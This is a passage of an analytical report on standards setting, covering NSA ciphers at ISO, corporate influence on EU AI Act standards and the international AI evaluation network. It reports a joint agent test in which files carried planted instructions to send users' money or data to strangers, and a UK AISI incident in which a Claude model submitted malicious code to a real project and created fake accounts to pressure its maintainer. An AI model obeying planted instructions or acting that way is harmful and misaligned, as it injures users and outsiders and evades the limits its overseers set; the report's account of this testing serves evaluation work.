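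The committee needed a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, to treat the draft as having consensus.

| Ballot result known by | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot passed the threshold, but the experts decided that serious objections remained and asked for another draft. By then the editors had removed all the smaller versions of the ciphers, which had been the main reason to use them in tiny devices. In April 2018 eight countries in the working group voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The group recorded that it had judged only whether there was enough confidence in the ciphers, not whether they were secure.

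Seven months later, Simon and Speck became ISO standards anyway, for a narrower purpose. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO published two documents in November 2018 on using them in radio tags. The group that chooses ciphers for general use, whose members remembered Dual EC, had refused them, but another part of ISO accepted them.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

The suspicion also spread to older NSA work that was probably harmless. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which computers use for digital signatures and for agreeing on keys. Part of each curve's definition comes from an arbitrary starting number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification".

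The method put each seed through a function that scrambled it, so nobody could choose a curve and work backwards to its seed. But the NSA could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described how such a search might work, given enough freedom to choose. The best available account of where the seeds came from was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made them from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise. He had forgotten the exact words, and he died in 2023.

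On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found how the NIST elliptic curve seeds were generated. They came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the date and time. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked this by reproducing the seeds with his own program. The seed for P-256, a very widely used curve, dates from the early hours of 16 August 1997, Greenwich time.

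Valsorda then estimated that the NSA would have had about a billion options even if it had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable results from each. The search that Bernstein and Lange described needed about a trillion times as many. Valsorda considers a billion too few to target a small class of weak curves or to plant a back door that only the agency could use. It remains unexplained why the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, but his estimate allows for that.

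Most specialists trusted the curves before the discovery, but Valsorda thinks years of speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography, which was partly why he offered a reward for the answer. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) also says the missing explanation eroded trust. The NSA could have avoided this by publishing a few lines of code in 2000. The same disclosure would have been awkward for the agency in the case of Dual EC, where it had discouraged any open method of producing Q.

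### Where volume stopped helping

China supplied far more documents than the NSA ever did, but the NSA made the larger change to a single text. At ISO it replaced an entire draft and inserted Dual EC, a generator that the other countries had been ready to leave out. If the NSA had not intervened, ISO would almost certainly have published the standard without it. China's clearest results are the smart-city working group and the basic documents on the internet of things. Somebody else might well have produced those, though perhaps later and with different definitions, since South Korea and Japan were competing in many of the same fields.

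Submitting many proposals worked best for China where other countries had no strong view or could judge the text for themselves. A delegate can read a list of smart-city terms and object to the bad ones. Network operators could also judge New IP, and they decided that they did not need it. But most delegates cannot tell a good cipher or constant from a bad one, so they have to trust the people who made it. In 2003 the NSA had that trust and used it to get Dual EC adopted.

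A decade later the NSA had better designs, the editors' posts, the expertise and several years to make its case. It kept sending new drafts to a group that wanted an account of how the designers had tested their own ciphers. ISO's rules let the doubters insist on this, since eight votes out of 22 could block a two-thirds majority. More drafts without that account could not have changed their minds. On the elliptic curves, by contrast, sceptics no longer have to take the agency's word for where the seeds came from, because they can run Valsorda's program and get the same numbers.

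## AI companies in the ISO and European standards committees

The committees that write formal AI standards have to decide questions that can't be settled with a program like Valsorda's, such as how much risk to job applicants or patients is acceptable. One of them, SC 42, is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee that handled Office Open XML. Another, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose members are the national bodies of 34 countries.

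JTC 21's standards can carry legal weight under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, but leaves much of the detail to standards. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, JTC 21 drafts it, and the national bodies comment and vote. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is the easiest. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate code of practice.

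### Late standards and a later law

The Commission made its first request for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first one, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how a provider of high-risk AI should organise its governance, documentation and control of a system over its lifetime. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for public enquiry in May 2026, as did its drafts on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, and logging, *prEN 18229-1*, which are planned for publication in January and May 2027.

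Under the original timetable, every rule in the EU's AI Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites late standards in its preamble as one of the reasons.

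In interviews for *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, some participants said they suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 because those companies would rather write standards at ISO. Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying. Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December 2025 issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. The delay gave companies that sell high-risk systems more time whatever its cause, but that does not show that they caused it.

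To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let JTC 21 publish a draft without the usual final vote if the national bodies had approved it at the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that any comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version. They also asked for small drafting groups of already active experts. Both measures favour people who have been in the working groups from the start over those who can only comment on a finished draft. EN 18286 seems to have had its final vote anyway, since its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records one that closed on 11 June 2026.

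### Who takes part

According to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. In January 2025 its chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and the convenors of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. People who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies supplied nearly everyone at the international level. The latest ISO figures the Observatory could find were from 2004, when industry and consultants made up half the participants.

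Leadership at JTC 21 is more mixed. The Danish national body runs the secretariat. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group that represents small firms, convenes the working group on quality and risk management. James Davenport of the University of Bath convenes the group on data and bias. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the full committee's meeting in November 2025.

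CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identity and employer. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others from colleagues' posts and conference pages. It found 143 people. The last row of the table contains everyone it did not assign to the other four groups.

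| | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143 people counted, Amazon had two and Google at least one. Four people are less than 3 percent of that total, so the count does not show that any single company dominates JTC 21.

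The count is also incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the search probably missed more than a quarter of them. The missing experts may differ from those it found, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who was missing. Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

A newer survey appears to contradict it. In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group chaired by the trade unions asked members and experts about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented (ETUC, 2025). In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier the Commission had acknowledged that industry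 was still the majority.

Consultants may account for the difference between the two counts. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn count described themselves as independents, the business share would fall from 55 to 38 percent, and both could be right. The Commission gave no breakdown, and the full results are on a platform closed to the public. Consultants don't have to say publicly who pays them, so even a complete list of employers would leave some interests hidden.

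### Influence through national committees

National standards bodies cast the votes at JTC 21, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Industry made up more than half of the French AI committee, while civil society made up 4 percent. On the British committee, 2 of the 89 members came from civil society.

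A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on, and cannot simply vote as their employer wants. Employers have their influence earlier, when the committee forms its position. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. In a group that small, one full-time specialist has a lot of influence. Another expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, and later learning that they all had the same line manager.

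The company employees on the AI committees have often spent years on standards and do much of the drafting, whereas most of the newcomers in the Swedish vote on Office Open XML only voted. But if seven colleagues from one company represent seven countries, a convenor may mistake that company's opinion for broad agreement.

### From ISO/IEC 42001 to EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that SC 42 completed in 2023, is the clearest test of this influence. It covers tasks such as setting policies, assigning responsibility and reviewing risks, but does not specify how accurate or fair a particular system must be. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the standard's editor was a Microsoft employee who also became JTC 21's editor on the subject.

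A person who worked on both committees described a strong push from the United States and large technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. JTC 21 routinely adopted international texts, and 8 of the 11 documents it had published by May 2025 came from ISO and the IEC. Companies that sell worldwide also had a reason to want one standard instead of two.

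The opponents objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. They also objected that risk in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company that sells software for screening job applicants could weigh the harm to applicants whom the software wrongly rejects against its own profits and opportunities. Someone who sat on both committees said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged this definition until it came up at JTC 21 in connection with a law.

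The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. JTC 21 then agreed to go through the ISO text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and replace the rest. The European Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's requirements on quality management. JTC 21 sent its own draft to a committee ballot in spring 2025 and to a public enquiry that closed in January 2026. The draft became EN 18286, the first of the requested standards to be finished, so the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 can't be the main reason the others are later still.

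ISO/IEC 42001 may also become a European standard. JTC 21 agreed in May 2025 to put it to a separate ballot, according to the June issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the enquiry ran until February 2026. Adoption would make the standard easier to use in Europe, but companies that follow it would not be presumed to meet the Act's rules on quality management.

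ISO/IEC 42001 most resembles ISO's own earlier practice. ISO gives its management standards a common structure, so the text is organised much like the older standards on quality and information security. ISO also expected SC 42 to use ISO's existing definition of risk. Large companies already knew this approach and could adopt it cheaply, which helps explain why they liked the result. ISO would very probably have written a similar standard with an editor from somewhere else, so the editor's employment at Microsoft is weak evidence that the company's internal rules shaped the text.

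The companies therefore got a starting text they liked, but could not get it accepted for the purpose that mattered most, because the Commission could refuse to give a standard legal effect. Nobody had that power over HTTP/2 or Encrypted Media Extensions. European committees have mostly adopted the ISO texts where the Commission has less at stake, as with terminology and background reports.

### What standards experts say

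Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, or who work for rival bodies. They chose people with varied roles and focused on one problem, harmful bias in large language models. The interviews are good evidence of how the process looks from inside, but weaker evidence of how common each view is or which clauses any company managed to change.

People interviewed for the study said that civil-society groups, small firms and poorer countries are underrepresented because of the money and time needed to take part. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that large technology companies pay specialists to work on standards 80 hours a week, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours. Delegations from poorer countries are less active in discussions and often abstain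 from votes. But one interviewee said AI was the most diverse area of standards work they had ever joined.

Wider participation has slowed the work. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and developers update their models far more often. Some interviewees complained about newcomers who could not attend regularly and reopened points on which the group had nearly agreed. Experienced company delegates may therefore prevail partly because they attend every meeting, whatever the quality of their arguments.

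The leading AI laboratories have mostly stayed out of these committees. Several people told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and some other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. The companies that Corporate Europe Observatory named at JTC 21 were mostly older technology firms and did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, both an older technology firm and a frontier developer, had at least one employee there.

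The absent companies have no tradition of this work and little commercial need for it. A browser needs shared standards to communicate with other companies' servers, but a language model works without an ISO standard on bias. JTC 21's focus on high-risk uses rather than general-purpose models may have given them even less reason to attend. They can still use standards that others write, and Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as an early user of ISO/IEC 42001. Roberts and Ziosi also found these companies more active in newer, faster organisations. They recommend that ISO handle well-understood problems and leave the newest testing methods to those organisations and to AI safety institutes.

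### Technical knowledge and acceptable risk

The European Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people, and that companies will be the main users of those specifications. It also rejects a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so people who work for AI providers would have to leave JTC 21.

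The committees are short of expertise. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, his slides for Davenport, the convenor asked for help with measures of bias and for more input on managing datasets. This shortage gives more influence to anyone who arrives with a prepared text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can determine how the draft is framed.

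Critics reply that some of the decisions are political. The Act requires the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but gives no number. Engineers can measure how often a hiring system rejects qualified women and qualified men, but their expertise does not determine how large a difference society should allow. Under a rule of thumb used in the United States, an employer that selects half of its male applicants should select at least 40 percent of its female applicants, four-fifths of the male rate. An interviewee in the Oxford study said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal under British equality law.

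The European consumer organisation BEUC proposes in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that EU law should not rely on standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. Before the vote on the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked legislators how far they were delegating political power to private bodies.

The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them help design a test for bias, but a poor reason to let them choose the pass mark. Committees often avoid setting a pass mark by prescribing a procedure instead. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that this makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A company could complete every required step and still sell a system that discriminates. If the standard has no pass mark, the company is the first to judge what is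 acceptable, and a regulator or court may disagree only after people have been harmed.

### Funded seats and national votes

EU Regulation 1025/2012 provides for four interests to be represented in European standards work, and the EU pays one organisation to represent each. ANEC represents consumers, ETUC represents workers, ECOS represents the environment, and Small Business Standards represents small firms. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000 for all their standards work, not just AI. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), the four organisations may join any committee as observers and any working group as experts. They cannot vote on a draft, but they may attach a formal opinion that the national bodies see before voting.

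In the same presentation, ETUC describes the business model of standards work as "pay to play". It has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to cover standards in all fields, and some 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. To influence the votes at JTC 21, it would need an expert in each of the 34 national bodies. It says the right to give an opinion is "nice to have" but has "limited teeth", and it hardly uses that right. None of the four has an automatic seat at ISO, where many European texts begin.

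The funded organizations have done better in the working groups. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that produced EN 18286, and ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to that standard from the beginning. Civil-society experts also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. These are the participants' own assessments. Working drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a clause to the person who proposed it. In a consultation on revising the regulation, the European Commission still listed balanced participation among the system's major challenges.

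Under a 2022 amendment to the regulation, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request from the Commission, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. This mainly affected ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies are members and can vote directly, because CEN and CENELEC already decided by national votes. The Commission left ETSI out of its AI request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. A company can no longer vote in its own name on these decisions, but it can still join several national committees and help decide how each of them votes.

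Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about secrecy and corporate dominance at JTC 21. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had told her it had no official statistics on whom the experts represented. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

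## The international network of AI safety institutes

Roberts and Ziosi recommended that ISO leave the newest AI testing methods to faster organisations, including AI safety institutes. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union pool this work in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the members finished their first joint guidance on testing AI models. They drew most on an American draft, although the American institute has far less money than the British one and is not listed as a participant in two of the Network's three joint tests.

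### From safety to measurement

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which was called the US AI Safety Institute when the Network began. CAISI founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members first met in San Francisco, when the group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

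CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). UK AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. Some members of the network borrow people from elsewhere. For one joint test, Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

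In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and the Network took its present name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The new name also leaves out the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names. This probably made it easier for all ten members to stay, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is, or whether to regulate it, can still agree on how to run a fair test.

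The UK became the Network's coordinator at the same time. UK AISI said that in 2026 the coordinator would lead the effort to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance. At ISO, an editor and a secretariat would share that work.

### Three joint tests

By then the members had tested AI models together three times.

| Test | Published | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2024 | A pilot on one model | US, UK, Singapore |
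| Second | February 2025 | Safety in different languages | Singapore, Japan, UK |
| Third | July 2025 | Agents: fraud and data leaks | Singapore |
| Third | July 2025 | Agents: cybersecurity | UK |

The pilot was a proof of concept for the San Francisco meeting, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader of the third test. The published lists for the second and third tests have nine participants and omit the United States, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* puts the number of countries at ten. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* also implies ten participants in the third.

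The third and most ambitious test was of agents, which are AI systems that use tools, such as a mailbox or a payment service, to carry out tasks. The members gave two models 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but risky, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

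An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a planted instruction, or handled a risky task safely. The larger, closed model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller model, which anyone could download, passed about 23 percent. In the second test, which used ordinary conversation, pass rates had reached about 99 percent in the best categories.

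The testers recorded a failure when an agent did harm, but also when it refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, could not work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the innocent tasks failed in execution. Each model attempted each task only once per language, and a gap of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on what they learned about testing than on the scores.

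One lesson was that language models can mark agents' work differently from people. Two further models marked the work, as did people fluent in each language. One model disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the people recorded a failure because the agent had partly complied, while the models sometimes recorded a pass.

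Singapore used Moonshot, its own testing software, to run the main fraud and leakage tests. It also wrote the marking guides that the other members used and led the analysis. This gave it considerable say over what counted as a safe answer, but the other members did more than follow its instructions. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. France pointed out that Singapore had prompted the marking models to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and tried a different prompt. South Korea varied the randomness of one model's answers and found no significant effect on its pass rate. Members also argued over borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

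The UK's cybersecurity strand had fewer testers. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

### The guidance on automated evaluation

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement from San Diego. Most were general, for example that an evaluation needs a clear objective and that others should be able to repeat it. The Network also listed five open questions, including how much evaluators should disclose. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), longer guidance for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models made by others, was complete by the time the members met in Seoul in July.

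*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists 27 references. IMDA is Singapore's media and technology regulator, METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and RAND is an American research organisation.

| Issued by | References |
|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISI | 3 |
| UK AISI | 3 |
| UK AISI and CAISI together | 1 |
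| IMDA | 2 |
| European Commission | 1 |
| METR | 2 |
| RAND | 1 |
| Other papers | 14 |

Four of the ten members issued the ten government works, while Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea issued none. A count by issuer understates the British share, because Cozmin Ududec of UK AISI is an author of seven of the 27 works, including six of the 14 other papers. None of the 27 is a report on a joint test.

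The main American source is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released for comment on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's guidance covers the first two in the same order and leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It mentions the draft ten times before the bibliography, usually as a place to find more detail.

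The Network also says the draft guided its three principles of test design. Comparability means marking every model's answers in the same way, although each model may get different instructions if the aim is to measure its best performance. External validity means testing under conditions close to real use, so a test of a customer-service model should resemble real customer service. Cost control means choosing how many questions to ask, and how often, with the budget in mind.

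The advice on elicitation comes largely from the UK. Elicitation means drawing out abilities that a model has but does not show by default, for example with better instructions or extra tools. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, it can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power for training would, so a tester who skips it may judge a dangerous model harmless. The American draft uses the term "performance optimisation" for the same activity, but the Network adopted the British term.

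Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers adjust their instructions until the model does well on a set of questions, its score on those questions partly reflects their effort. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three groups and refers to UK AISI's protocol for the details. Testers study the model's behavior on two to five questions, use 70 to 80 percent of the questions to improve their instructions, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With 200 questions, they might explore with 4, tune with 150 and report results on 46.

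Keeping questions back makes the final score less precise. For a model that gets half the answers right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 46 questions, compared with about 7 if all 200 had counted. The guidance therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of questions in each set is what matters. The split is a version of ordinary practice in machine learning, where researchers have long kept test data apart from the data they use to build a model. Another competent group would probably have recommended something similar.

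The guidance cites a handbook for testing AI applications from Singapore's IMDA on matching tests to a business's needs, starting with a small trial, and automatic marking. It also names two software packages, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, always together. Both include many public benchmarks. The guidance requires neither package, but it advises most evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, and those who install Inspect or Moonshot will probably look first at the ones it includes. The UK and Singapore may therefore influence the choice of benchmarks more through their software than through the text of the guidance.

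The July guidance leaves out one point the members had agreed on in February, that evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures. This was the subject of the second joint test and a large part of the third. The guidance mentions languages in its introduction but makes no recommendation about them.

### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance deals mainly with capabilities, or what a model can do. It excludes red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards, and tests of propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes tests that need specialists to judge a model's professional skill, studies of how much a model helps people do things they could not do otherwise, and tests of agents. It does not explain how to build a new test. For several of these subjects, it refers readers to other work, including the American draft,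 METR's protocol for agents and RAND's advice on studying human performance.

The Network says it began with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. That is a sensible reason, but many of the harder safety questions are in the excluded areas. An evaluator who followed every recommendation could learn a good deal about how well a model answers science questions, but little about whether it would commit fraud.

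The Seoul papers go a little further, each taking up a question left open in February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the software around a model. Canada's wrote about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do first when money and time are short. The institutes published the papers under their own names, so the Network has not adopted them as common guidance.

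### The American claim to the consensus

CAISI published its account of the San Diego consensus on 13 February 2026. It wrote that the consensus reflected many of its ongoing efforts, and gave the draft of AI 800-2 as an example. It also promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and described its participation as a way to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence. UK AISI also described the eight points but did not credit them to any one member.

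The February points are weak evidence for the American claim. They are so broad that almost any group of testers could have written them, and CAISI released its draft in January, after the San Diego discussions, so the influence may have run in both directions. The July guidance is stronger evidence because it covers the same subject as the American draft and follows most of its outline. CAISI had also hosted the San Diego meeting, where automated evaluation was the main topic.

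The Network does not seem to have waited for the final American text. It cites the initial public draft, and most of the web pages in its bibliography were accessed on 27 March 2026, four days before CAISI's comment period closed. Other members could read and criticise the draft, but CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can't easily find out whether a company asked for a change and got it.

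AI companies may have influenced the draft at an earlier stage. According to NIST, the draft's practices reflect CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models in partnership with leading American AI organisations. That experience is a good reason to listen to CAISI, but it depended on the companies' cooperation.

### Who can test an unreleased model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. France ran its variation of the third joint test on a model it hosted itself, and South Korea compared open models of different sizes. But an institute usually needs an agreement with the developer to test a closed model before its release.

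In the United States these agreements are voluntary. Under President Biden, leading companies promised to share details of their models with CAISI's predecessor, according to the Associated Press. The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements on national-security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes three years of testing frontier models in partnership with industry. UK AISI also lists a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

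An agreement also has to settle how much access testers get. A developer may let testers send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would. It may also switch off the model's safeguards, allow testers to train the model further, or let them examine its internal calculations. More access generally gives testers a more accurate picture of the model but exposes more of the developer's secrets.

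UK AISI's access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows what an institute can learn this way. In July 2026, the institute ran Mythos 5 in a cyber test with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access. UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. That October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It said no harm had resulted. An institute that could test only the public version, with the safeguards on, might not have seen this behaviour. The Network's guidance doesn't cover such a test, because it covers neither agents nor propensities.

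This dependence on developers limits what can become a common method. If a test needs a model with its safeguards off, members without that access cannot repeat it and have little reason to adopt it. A method that works on public benchmarks and released models is useful to all ten members. The Network may have started with automated tests for other reasons, but these tests were also among the few every member could run.

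The Network's method also uses developers' own results. A company that hosts a model may run a cheaper, less accurate version of it, and an outside tester may not notice. The Network therefore advises testers to check a few early answers against the developer's reported scores or other published results, and to investigate any large difference. This is practical advice, but for a new model the developer's score may be the only one available. An evaluator who gets a lower result may suspect a mistake in the test before doubting the developer.

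Some methods have to stay secret. In its Seoul paper, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for test questions about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help criminals or let developers train their models on the test. Members of a network can share such material privately with governments they trust, but a public standard would have to describe the test without revealing its contents.

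By September 2026 leading AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but access alone does not solve these problems. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to get useful results from it. In October, while frontier developers were planning their own standards authority, UK AISI proposed working with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. UK AISI also said it did not seek to impose requirements on developers. An institute in that position needs to persuade the companies whose models it wants to examine.

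### CAISI moves closer to the White House

CAISI was struggling while other members worked from its draft. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run CAISI as acting director. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

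On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a White House official's explanation that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

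Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Neither side could point to an altered finding. But CAISI has published no recent reports for outsiders to compare with other institutes' results, which makes such a change harder to detect.

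CAISI has continued to write guidance, including a document it issued with two other agencies in October under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train and test AI agents. CAISI could therefore keep supplying drafts to the Network while publishing little about its own tests.

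ISO's experts rejected two ciphers designed by the NSA because they no longer trusted the agency. The Network's members depend less on trust when they read AI 800-2, since a statistician in Kenya or Canada can judge whether its advice is sound. Trust matters more when CAISI reports that an unreleased model is safe and few other members have access to it.

### Who should run the Network

The UK coordinates the network, but there are different proposals for who should do so permanently. In one, the members would take turns running a secretariat, and in another, a single organisation would always run it. A rotating secretariat would give each member a chance to choose subjects and prepare drafts, but a small institute might struggle to spare the staff, and work could slow down at each handover. A fixed secretariat would keep experienced staff, but unless they answered to all the members, it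 would also give its host the kind of opportunities Büthe and Mattli described at ISO to set the agenda.

Funding complicates both plans. If the UK stopped coordinating, its institute would still have about eight times CAISI's budget and would probably still write many of the drafts. A secretariat with its own funds could pay a smaller institute to prepare a draft. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 10 November 2026 (Government.nl, 2026), governments agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, but a shared secretariat would also need regular funding.

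### Borrowed work or influence

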